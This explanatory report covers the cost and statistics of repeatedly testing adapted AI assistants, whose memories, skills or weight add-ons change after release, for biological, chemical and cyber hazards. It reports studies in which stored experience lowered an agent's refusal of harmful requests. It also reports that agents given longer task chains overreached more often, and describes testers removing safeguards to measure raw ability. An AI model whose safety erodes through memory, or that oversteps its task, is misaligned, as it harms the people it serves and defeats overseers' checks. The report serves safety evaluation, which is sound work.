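# The cost of repeatedly testing adapted AI states for hazardous capabilities

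## Adapted AI states, hazardous capability tests and the cost of repeating them

A hazardous capability test checks whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological or chemical weapon or a cyber attack. AI developers run these tests before releasing a new model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. Some are automated quizzes, and others are experiments with human volunteers that take months.

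Hazardous capability testing developed around a single version of a model, the one released. Many AI systems now keep changing after release. They store memories of their work, save procedures for later use and sometimes continue training, so one released model can end up running as thousands of instances that differ from each other and from the version its developer tested. Finding out whether those instances have become more dangerous requires testing them, and testing them again as they change. This takes money for computing, specialists' hours and waiting time, and the total grows with the number of instances.

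### How one model becomes a thousand

Suppose a developer deploys copies of one model as assistants at 1,000 companies. On the first day, every copy is identical to the *base state*, the shared model before any adaptation. Six months later, the copies differ. A contract laboratory's assistant has several hundred notes on failed experiments and how staff fixed them. A security firm's assistant has saved scripts for probing networks. An accountancy practice's assistant has stored a lot of information about invoices. An *adapted state* is one of these assistants at a given moment, with its own memory, skills, tools or changed weights.

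Stored memory is the simplest source of change. The assistant's software saves notes or past conversations, and when a new request comes in, it adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Saved skills work similarly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder with written instructions for a class of tasks and, optionally, scripts, templates or worked examples. An assistant can also gain tools, which are programs it can run, including ones it wrote itself.

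Other changes involve the weights. A developer can train a small set of extra weights for each customer and load it on top of the shared model only for that customer's requests. The developer can also continue training the shared model, which changes its own weights.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides the routes slightly differently, into model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent's steps run), and describes them all with one update rule, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is the agent's current parts, τ is the record of the task it has just done, r is the feedback it received, and θ′ is the agent afterwards. Since each new state depends on the last one, two assistants that start out identical will diverge if they receive different work, so we learn little about the accountant's assistant by testing the laboratory's.

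### Why the base state's result may not carry over

There is fairly good evidence that accumulated experience changes how safely an agent behaves, even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and keep a summary of the strategies it used. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in safety in a simulated household, where every stored experience came from a harmless task. The success rate of attacks, measured every 20 steps, rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level.

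*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. Safety violations accumulated over time, even for an assistant with no memory, because the mail itself was growing more sensitive. To separate this from the effect of memory, the researchers froze the assistant's memory at several points and put the same fixed requests to each frozen copy and to a version without memory. The assistants with memory still did worse, and the gap tended to widen as memory grew. Anyone testing the 1,000 assistants needs the same set-up, with a read-only copy, fixed questions and the base state alongside, because a test that writes into an assistant's memory changes what is being tested.

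These results concern what an agent is willing to do, whereas hazardous capability tests mostly measure what it is able to do, and an agent can refuse less without becoming more able. The best evidence on ability comes from skills. Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks on 18 combinations of model and software, with and without skills that people had prepared. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 18.9 percentage points on cybersecurity tasks and 28.8 on natural science tasks, the two fields closest to the dangers at issue. It also depended on the software around the model. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, passed 43.0% of tasks in one software shell and 42.1% in another. With skills, it passed 61.2% and 53.1%. A tester who knew the model and the skill folder but not the shell could therefore have misjudged the pass rate by eight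 percentage points.

Adaptation does not always improve scores. Li and colleagues found that scores fell by 8 to 12 points when agents wrote their own skills just before attempting a task, partly because the agents wrote confident but wrong instructions. By contrast, *SkillAxe* (2026) reports that a spreadsheet assistant with 69 skills built up from practice tasks passed 52% of its tests, far more than it passed with none. This set-up looks more like a company assistant that accumulates skills over months, though results from one spreadsheet tool are weak evidence.

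None of these experiments measured whether adaptation had brought a state closer to being useful for making a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the 1,000 assistants are probably no more dangerous than the base state, but a handful, in laboratories or security firms, might be more dangerous. Existing tests are not well suited to finding them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that different benchmarks capture different parts of a change of state, such as exposure through tools, the recognition of risks, or personalised answers.

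Developers mostly assume that adapted states do not need new tests for hazardous capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on assistants that each have their own cloud computer and run on its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports new tests of how dots behave. In one, when OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for moderate overreach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, with no severe cases. For biological, chemical and cyber ability, however, OpenAI carried over the ratings of GPT-6 Astra. That is reasonable in cybersecurity, because the model is already rated at the higher of the company's two danger levels and stored memory could not raise the rating further. In biology the model is rated at the lower level, so carrying over the rating assumes that stored memory does not raise its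 ability to the higher one.

### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI companies' published safety policies as sets of commitments to apply specified safeguards if a model crosses a threshold in a given field. These safeguards range from restricting access to verified users to withholding the model.

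Developers define these thresholds by what people could do with the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In cybersecurity, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

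Developers judge whether a model has reached the CB-1 threshold by setting a warning score for each test and weighing the results together, because no single test can settle the question. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the warning scores on two of Anthropic's three kinds of automated test for CB-1, but the company still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold. It chose to treat the model as if it had. Specialists can spend days on that kind of judgement for one model, but a programme covering 1,000 assistants has to ration their time.

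### Why testers remove the safeguards

A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore often use a *variant without safeguards*, which has refusals and filters removed, so that the score reflects only ability. Developers usually call this the "helpful-only" version.

Refusals can distort scores substantially. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge behind biological threats, with a warning score of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This adjustment takes less work than testing a separate variant, but it gives only an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

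Anthropic took several of its scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. When testing an adapted state this way, a tester can easily copy the laboratory assistant's notes and skill folders onto the variant. A weight add-on is harder to transfer because the developer trained it to fit the ordinary model, and it may work less well with altered weights. If the combination scores low, testers can't be sure whether the adapted state lacks the ability or the add-on works poorly with the variant.

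Even with refusals removed, a test may not reveal everything a system can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capabilities.

### The four kinds of test

A *question set* is an automated test of fixed questions with short answers that a machine can grade. The Virology Capabilities Test, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use, has 322 questions about what went wrong in a described laboratory experiment, some with images. In OpenAI's version, the model must pick all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones. Human virologists averaged about 22%. GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's version. Question sets are easy to repeat exactly, which helps when comparing an assistant in March with the same assistant in June. But as Zhang points out, they poorly represent the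 back-and-forth of an actual attempt to do harm.

In an *agent task*, the system works through many steps with tools in a simulated environment, and software grades the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one from Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model predicts how well variants of a harmless type of virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. OpenAI's version gives the model 5,000 measured examples, a computer for writing code, and 1,100 new variants to rank. Cybersecurity agent tasks have the system look for flaws in real software and try to exploit them. Agent tasks are closer to real work than quizzes are, and they detect the effect of saved tools and scripts, which a quiz can miss entirely.

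In *expert red-teaming*, specialists test by hand what dangerous help a system can give. For Mythos 5.1, experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insight that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. Specialists notice things that a grading script would miss, but when they disagree this much, one expert's rating of each assistant would be weak evidence.

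A *human uplift study* compares what people achieve with and without the AI system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the system. Its main measure is the ratio U = performance with AI ÷ performance without it. If volunteers score 20 points on a planning task unaided and 50 with the assistant, then U = 2.5. Developers phrase their thresholds in terms of help given to people, and only this one of the four tests measures that help directly. The paper also notes that a large study can take months to plan, run and analyse.

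A *full assessment* is the most thorough evidence a developer uses to decide whether a system crosses a threshold, and it includes expert red-teaming or an uplift study. A *screening test* is a cheap test used to decide which states need a full assessment. *Escalation* means sending a state from a cheaper test to a more expensive one. Developers already do something similar with whole models. For example, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers the trials unlikely to change its risk assessment.

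### Counting the cost

A *fixed cost* is one that the tester pays once, however many states the test covers. Building OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, was a fixed cost. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and composed three questions on each. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions, and 12 more took the test to set a human standard. A *marginal cost* is what each further state or repetition adds, such as the computing for one more pass through the questions.

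A test reaches *saturation* when scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another, and its owner then has to build a new one. OpenAI suspects that TroubleshootingBench is approaching saturation and is considering retiring it.

For a programme of repeated testing, the basic account is:

**yearly cost = fixed cost + (states × rounds per year × repetitions × cost per run)**

A *round* is one pass over all the states due for testing. Testers repeat each task within a round because the same system can give different answers to the same question, so a single run may mislead. In one round, Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks on 18 systems under two conditions, with three repetitions, and produced 9,396 result files.

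Suppose, with invented prices, that a question set costs $100,000 to build and $5 per run. If the developer tests each of the 1,000 assistants four times a year and runs each test five times, that makes 1,000 × 4 × 5 = 20,000 runs. They cost $100,000, as much as building the question set, and bring the yearly total to $200,000. Testing only the base state, once, with five runs, would cost $100,025, nearly all of it for building the test. If a run costs $500 instead of $5, as a long agent task might, the yearly total for the 1,000 assistants is $10.1 million, and reducing the fixed cost would save very little of that.

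Dollars measure only part of the cost of repeated testing, so it helps to count computing, expert hours and elapsed time separately. These can't be freely converted into one another. Suppose each question-set run takes an hour. A round of 5,000 runs would take one machine about seven months, while a thousand machines would finish it in five hours for roughly the same amount of money.

Expert hours are harder to add. If a specialist needs 40 hours to probe one assistant, four rounds of testing 1,000 assistants take 160,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for a year. A developer can hire several specialists to work in parallel, but few people know enough about biological weapons to do this testing.

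Elapsed time is the hardest of the three to reduce. If volunteers need eight weeks in a laboratory to try a procedure, fail and try again, the study lasts eight weeks. Extra money can pay for more volunteers, which makes the result more precise but doesn't make it arrive sooner. The assistant at the customer's site keeps learning during the study, but the result applies to the copy that the testers froze two months earlier.

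Most published prices for hazardous capability tests come from tests of released models in their base state. Applying them to adapted states assumes that a run costs the same, but it may cost more because an assistant that retrieves pages of old notes has more text to process for every answer. Making the frozen copies also adds to the cost. The published prices are therefore better treated as minimum estimates for adapted states.

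### Missed dangers and false alarms

If nobody has the resources to assess every assistant fully, the programme depends on how well the screening test sorts them. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous states that the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-dangerous states that it lets pass.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests ten assistants, two of which are dangerous. The question set flags both dangerous assistants and two harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 100% (2 of 2) and its specificity is 75% (6 of 8). To avoid the two false alarms, the developer raises the score needed to trigger a flag. The test now flags only one assistant, which is dangerous. Specificity rises to 100%, but sensitivity falls to 50%, and the dangerous assistant that the test missed goes back into use.

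Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, in uplift studies, overlooking a system that pushes someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. The same reasoning favours a screening test that flags too many states over one that misses dangerous ones. But false alarms take expert time to clear, and that time grows with the number of harmless states. If ten of the 1,000 assistants are dangerous, a test with the same 75% specificity flags about 250 harmless ones. At 40 expert hours each, clearing them takes 10,000 hours every round.

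## Running question sets on every state

Question sets are usually the cheapest of the four kinds of test, so they are the obvious choice for testing all 1,000 assistants every few months. A tester can work out the cost from public price lists. It is harder to tell whether the scores will reveal a small change in one assistant, which depends mainly on the number of questions.

### What one pass costs

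AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For one state in one round, the bill is:

**cost = questions × repetitions × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + grading)**

Output makes up most of the cost, because current models write out long reasoning before they answer and the customer pays for that text too. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* page gives measured costs for a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In November 2026 the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, answered 96.5% correctly. Each question used 8,440 output tokens, took 1.7 minutes and cost 9.5 cents. The ten best models cost between 2 and 33 cents per question. The set has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, so one pass costs about $19 with Argon and between $4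 and $65 across the top ten. The research group Epoch AI runs most models on this set 16 times, which would cost about $300 with Argon.

GPQA Diamond does not test for hazardous capabilities, but its format is close to that of the question sets that do. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test takes 500 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, each question costs 0.4 cents for input and 32 cents for output. One pass through the test then costs $104, and five passes cost $522. A script can grade multiple-choice answers for free, and a cheaper model such as GPT-6.2 Sol could grade short written answers for about half a cent each.

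The number of output tokens is the least certain part of this estimate. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. In its tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, while its score rose from 58 to 66. A tester who wants to know the most a state can do has to pay for the high setting. The tester also has to use the same setting in every round, or a change in effort will look like a change in the assistant. Lower token prices don't always mean a lower bill. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than its predecessor, even after Anthropic cut one of its prices by three-quarters, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

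List prices are only a rough guide. A developer testing its own model pays for machines, which probably costs less than the list price. An outside tester may have trouble reaching the right model. Claude Fable 5.2 also costs $8 and $40, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, safeguards automatically send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. Someone who ran a virology quiz through public access could therefore be scoring a mixture of Fable 5.2 and the older Claude Opus 5. OpenAI sells specialised models to approved customers, at $10 and $50 for life sciences and $20 and $100 for cybersecurity.

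### What an adapted state adds

An adapted assistant includes its memory in the prompt for every question. If the laboratory's assistant has 50,000 tokens of notes and skill instructions, loading them at $8 per million tokens adds 40 cents per question, more than the question and answer cost together.

Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens to store text for 12 hours and $0.40 per million to reuse it. The laboratory's notes would cost $1 to store and then 2 cents per question. Anthropic charges half as much for reuse with Fable 5.2.

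Testers who can wait for results save more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing, in which the provider chooses when to run requests, at half the standard rate. Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), also halves all prices, including those for cached text, for batches sent directly to Anthropic. OpenAI takes 30% off for results within two hours and 40% off for results within eight. A quarterly round of tests can easily wait that long.

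| Five passes of 322 questions on GPT-6.2 Astra | One state | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| No memory loaded | $522 | $522,000 |
| 50,000 tokens of memory, no caching | $1,166 | $1,166,000 |
| The same memory, cached | $555 | $555,000 |
| The same memory, cached, at half price | $277 | $277,000 |

The last row is a favourable case. Caching works across questions only if every prompt opens with the same text, and many assistants retrieve different notes for each question. Batched questions may also run after the cached text has expired. Retrieval usually brings in less text, though, and 5,000 tokens of notes cost only 4 cents without caching. Very large memories are more of a problem because OpenAI doubles the price of input and raises the price of output by half once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens.

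The tester also has to restore the frozen copy after each question. Otherwise, an assistant that saves notes on its work would reach question 200 with notes on the previous 199, and a second pass would partly test its memory of the first. If the memory is a set of text files, restoring it costs almost nothing. If the assistant has its own computer, every question needs a fresh one. OpenAI charges 3 cents per 20-minute session for a hosted machine with 1 GB of memory and 12 cents for one with 4 GB. The 1,610 answers in five passes would therefore cost $48 or $193 per assistant, so the larger machine could add more to the bill than the notes do. Billing by the minute, which OpenAI offers for some sessions, would cut these costs by up to three-quarters.

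For states with weight add-ons, one group of machines can test every state by keeping a single copy of the shared model loaded and switching only the add-on. If the model takes up 500 GB and each add-on 5 GB, a thousand add-ons need 5,000 GB of storage, compared with 500,000 GB for a thousand complete models. Text cached under one add-on can't be reused with another, because its processed form depends on the weights. Developers and people who run open-weight models themselves will do most of this testing, since OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

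### Writing the questions

In a February 2026 article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. On that estimate, the virology test cost about $1,240 per question to build, compared with 17 cents for an adapted state's answer at the half-price rate.

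At $277 per state, four rounds a year for the 1,000 assistants cost about $1.1 million. The total spent on answers passes the $0.4 million construction cost during the second round.

Building question sets is also a recurring cost, because models saturate them. Righetti points out that much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models could not beat experts, and that models now beat most benchmarks within months. If a $0.4 million set lasts half a year, the fixed cost is $0.8 million a year.

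Comparing an assistant with its base state is less demanding in this respect. The question set only has to leave room for the score to rise, and doesn't have to be too hard for the model. The Virology Capabilities Test still leaves room, since GPT-6 Astra scores 56% on it. GPQA Diamond would be nearly useless, because Gemini 4 Argon gets only about seven of its 198 questions wrong, so a real gain of three points in an assistant built on Argon could hardly show up.

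### Shortening the set

Researchers have been cutting the cost of running question sets since at least 2023, when the main complaint was the expense of comparing many models. Running *HELM*, a broad set of tests that Stanford University released in 2022, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in computing, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a history of these costs. The same article describes an early case of testing many states of one model. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 snapshots of its Pythia models from during training, and researchers found that testing snapshots could cost more than the training.

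Most shortening methods exploit the fact that many questions are redundant. Item response theory, which comes from research on school and university exams, gives each question its own curve for how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A common version is:

**p(θ) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of answering correctly without the ability, for example by guessing. With four options, c is about 0.25. If a = 2 and b = 1, a model with ability −1 has a 26% chance of answering correctly, a model with ability 1 has a 62% chance, and a model with ability 3 has a 99% chance. The question helps distinguish models with abilities near 1, but is of little use for comparing two models that are both far below or both far above that level.

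Anchor items are a few questions that stand in for the rest. The tester groups questions that past models tended to get right or wrong together, picks one from each group and weights it by the group's size. According to the history, tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to reduce MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Anchor Points used between 1 and 30 examples to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on a set of language tests.

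Adaptive testing chooses the questions as it goes. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the test starts from a middling estimate of a model's ability and updates it after each answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five that would reduce the uncertainty most, and stops once the uncertainty falls below a set limit. Using 41 of the 5,600 questions in a test of common-sense reasoning, the method estimated ability with an average error of 0.16 on a scale from about −3 to 3. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also takes into account which wrong option a model chose. Its 41 best questions, about one in 770 of the full collection, gave a rank correlation of 0.85 with the full test, so the two tests agreed on the order of two models more than nine times in ten.

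Coarse-to-fine testing gives every system a short first test and runs longer tests only on the systems that warrant them. Flash-HELM applied this to *HELM*, running the thorough version only on the top candidates. In its designers' tests, this kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

Savings of that size would cut the bill for the 1,000 assistants from hundreds of thousands of dollars per round to a few thousand, but most of those savings probably don't apply to the assistants. Shortened tests preserve the order of different models, whose scores are often far apart. OpenRouter's list for GPQA Diamond runs from 96.5% down to 10%, while an assistant and its base state might differ by three points.

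*Zipbench* (2026) built shortened tests using models from one part of the score range and tried them on models outside it. The average error was 3.1 points for its own method, 3.8 for tinyBenchmarks and 9.4 for Anchor Points, so even the smallest error was as large as the shift at issue. These errors would partly cancel when an assistant is compared with its base state, because a short test would produce similar errors for two nearly identical systems.

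A more basic problem is that a short test contains too few changed answers. If adaptation changes one result in ten, a test of 100 questions has about ten changes. A gain of three points then means six or seven improvements and three or four losses. Ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about one time in six, so a split like that is weak evidence of a real gain.

Adaptation may also change a model in ways that other models' results don't predict. Notes on failed cell cultures might help the laboratory's assistant with only a dozen related questions, and a selection of 100 could omit most of them. The risk is greatest for states stronger than any model used to build the short test, which are the states a hazard test most needs to catch. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built short tests using weaker models and applied them to the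 top 30% of models. All but one of the methods that rely on past models' answers did worse than a random sample of questions.

Adaptive testing also needs a bank of questions with known difficulties. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that such a bank may not exist for safety-critical tests. Li, Tang and colleagues had public results from more than 3,000 models, but the owner of a confidential virology test will have far fewer. This shortage may matter less in future, because *Every Wrong Answer Counts* got usable estimates of its questions' properties from only five models.

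### How many questions a small shift needs

Suppose the base state and an assistant answer the same n questions. Each question scores +1 if only the assistant gets it right, −1 if only the base state does, and 0 if their results match. Let d be the share of questions whose result changed, and let s, the net shift, be the average score. If 6.5% of results improve and 3.5% get worse, then d is 10% and s is 3 percentage points.

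The required number of questions follows from the variance of these scores. The square of the score is 1 on a share d of the questions and 0 on the rest, so its average is d, and the variance is d − s². The average over n questions then has a standard error of √((d − s²) ÷ n). To detect the shift reliably, the tester needs it to be z_a + z_b standard errors in size, where z_a limits false alarms and z_b limits misses. Solving for n gives:

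**n = (z_a + z_b)² × (d − s²) ÷ s²**

With the usual choices of a 5% false alarm rate (z_a = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (z_b = 0.84), the example needs 7.85 × 0.0991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 860 questions. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to a model and a compressed copy of itself, a pair much like a base state and an adapted one.

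Testing both states on the same questions takes far fewer questions. Detecting the same shift by comparing two separate averages, at scores around 56%, would take about 4,300. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired comparison wherever practical, since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. But the tester has to keep the result of every question, not just the total. Zhuang and colleagues did not keep these results in their own trial, so they could not run the paired test they recommend.

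The 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test can therefore detect a shift of about 5 points in one assistant, but not a shift of 3. Detecting a shift of 1.5 points would take about 3,500 questions.

All these figures depend on the assumption that 10% of results change, which may be too low because some results would change even if the tester ran the base state twice. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs of the same model would give different results on a third of the questions. With that much noise, detecting the 3-point shift would take about 2,900 questions. The first thing to measure in a new programme is how often the base state's results differ between runs.

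Asking each question several times reduces this kind of noise. Suppose that 0.079 of the example's 0.099 variance comes from chance and 0.020 from real differences between the two states on particular questions. If each state answers every question five times and the tester compares the averages, the chance part falls to a fifth and the total falls to 0.036. The comparison then needs about 310 questions, and the virology test would have just enough. Each assistant would give 1,550 answers instead of 860, but this is cheaper than adding questions, because an extra answer costs cents and an extra question costs over $1,000.

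Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For instance, an assistant with notes on one of the procedures in TroubleshootingBench may improve on all three questions about it. Miller shows that ignoring such groups can understate the standard error by a factor of three. In his worst case, a tester would need about nine times as many questions as the simple formula suggests.

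The prompt can also shift scores by itself. Zhuang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt template moved scores on a general knowledge test by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change they saw from compression was 3.2 points. Loading 50,000 tokens of notes changes a prompt much more than rewording it does. Evaluators can check for this effect by giving the base state the same amount of unrelated text. If its score moves as much as the assistant's did, what the assistant learned probably isn't the cause.

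### Testing 1,000 states at once

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for one assistant, but across 1,000 unchanged assistants it produces about 50 false alarms per round, half of them for apparent gains. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of assistants, which gives 0.005% for each and keeps the chance of at least one false alarm per round at or below 5%. This raises z_a from 1.96 to 4.06 and the number of questions from 860 to about 2,600.

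Each round then takes 2.6 million answers, which cost about $450,000 with cached memory and half-price processing. The greater difficulty is finding 2,600 suitable questions. Writing them would cost about $3.3 million at the virology test's cost per question. Repeating each question reduces the number needed, but with the variances assumed above, even unlimited repetitions would still require about 530 questions. A programme would probably have to pool several existing sets.

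Coarse-to-fine testing also works for this problem and is the best way to reduce the cost. The tester first gives every assistant 860 questions and accepts the false alarms. About 50 unchanged assistants and most of the changed ones go on to a second run at the strict threshold. Because so few assistants reach the second run, the tester can collect about 4,500 answers from each, which gives a 99% chance of confirming a real 3-point shift. If few assistants have changed, the whole round takes about 1.1 million answers and costs around $190,000, less than half as much as giving every assistant the long test. The second run needs new questions, because repeating the first ones would partly reproduce the same chance results. This method therefore saves computing but requires an even larger question bank.

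Stopping rules could save more. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes checking the results during a run and ending it once they are clear enough, which needs no prior data on the questions. Testers would presumably find early on that most assistants are unchanged. The rule has to account for repeated checking, because a tester who checks after every question and stops at the first impressive result will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

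Even then, the 80% detection rate means the programme misses one in five assistants that really shifted by three points. A detected shift in score also does not establish that the assistant has become more or less dangerous.

### When refusals change between rounds

Repeated measurements by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggest that a tester comparing an assistant's scores from March and June would often be wrong to assume that nothing else had changed. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. Some cover topics that a model should refuse to discuss with ordinary users, and others cover harmless or borderline biology that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still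 refusing almost all the dangerous ones. Over about a month, the share of dangerous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. In earlier tests, the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46% to 74%.

The model names stayed the same. SecureBio traced the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks by the software around the models, and it suspects that Gemini has a new or stricter filter.

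BioTIER measures refusals, but a change in refusals also changes the score on a test of ability. Suppose a tester had given an Opus 5.5 assistant a biology quiz on both dates, and the filters had treated the quiz like SecureBio's harmless prompts. If the model gets 60% of the questions right when it answers, its score would have risen from 22% to 34% in a week without any change in what it knows. This 12-point rise is four times the shift in the example above, and all the assistants on that model would have shown it at the same time.

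Running the base state again in every round, on the same day and through the same access, removes most of this error and costs only as much as testing one more assistant. Some error remains because memory can also change whether a system refuses, as it did for Shao and colleagues' coding agent. On a quiz, such an agent could seem to have gained knowledge when it had only become more willing to answer. Testing a variant without safeguards reduces this problem. If the tester can't get one, the records should show for each question whether the system answered, the model refused or a filter intervened, and which model produced any answer.

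## Running agent tasks on every state

An agent task can show what a security firm's assistant has gained from its saved scripts. Running one costs much more than asking a question because the model has to reply hundreds of times and, before each reply, process the record of everything it has done so far.

### What one run costs

The bill for one state in one round is:

**cost = tasks × repetitions × (tokens read + tokens written + machine time + grading)**

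with each item in the brackets at its own price. The tokens read grow fastest. At each step, the agent's software sends the model its instructions and the record of the run, carries out the command that the model writes, and adds the result to the record. If the instructions take up s tokens and each step adds a tokens, then over k steps the model reads:

**k × s + a × k(k − 1) ÷ 2**

Suppose s is 5,000 tokens and a is 1,000, of which the model writes half and its tools return half. Over 120 steps, the model reads 7.7 million tokens. Over 240 steps, it reads 29.9 million, nearly four times as many, although the record never exceeds 244,000 tokens.

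Caching matters even more here than for question sets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, the 240-step run costs $244 without caching and about $21.50 with it. The cost with caching includes $4.90 for storing new text, $11.90 for rereading old text and $4.80 for writing. Some agents also replace older parts of the record with a summary. This slows the record's growth, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

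An assistant with 50,000 tokens of notes reads them at each of the 240 steps, which adds about $6 with caching and $96 without. The notes also count toward any token limit. Under a limit of 30 million tokens, the base state in this example gets 240 steps and the assistant with notes gets only 196, so the assistant could seem less able than its base state just because it ran out of tokens sooner. Giving both the same number of steps avoids this.

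The GPU time an agent uses on a task can cost as much as running the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* breaks down the cost of MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has a GPU for 24 hours in each. GPU time cost $2,700 out of a total of about $5,500. A biology task in which the agent trains its own predictive model could cost a similar amount.

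Grading is nearly free when a script can check the outcome, for example by looking for a hidden string that the agent could only have found by breaking in. Open-ended work costs more to grade. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning papers, the model's work on one paper cost about $400. Grading the result cost $66 with a small model as the judge and about $830 with a larger one, about twice as much as the work.

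### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's accounts

The fullest public cost data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents under the same conditions. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The average run cost $1.84, about 20 times the cost of a GPQA Diamond question on Gemini 4 Argon. An independent reproduction by the researcher Ndzomga cost $46,000.

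The $40,000 works out to about $4,400 per model. At that price, testing each of the 1,000 assistants once would cost $4.4 million. This is only a rough estimate, because none of the nine task sets tests for hazardous capabilities and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The leaderboard's total also covers only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would raise it to roughly $320,000. On τ-bench, a customer service test, one agent passed 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks on all eight. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and extra repetitions are most useful on the erratic ones.

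The software around the model affects the cost as much as the choice of test does. A $22,000 comparison called Exgentic found that costs differed by a factor of 33 between agent set-ups on identical tasks. A more expensive set-up can pass fewer tasks. On a web browsing test, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and passed 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and passed 42%.

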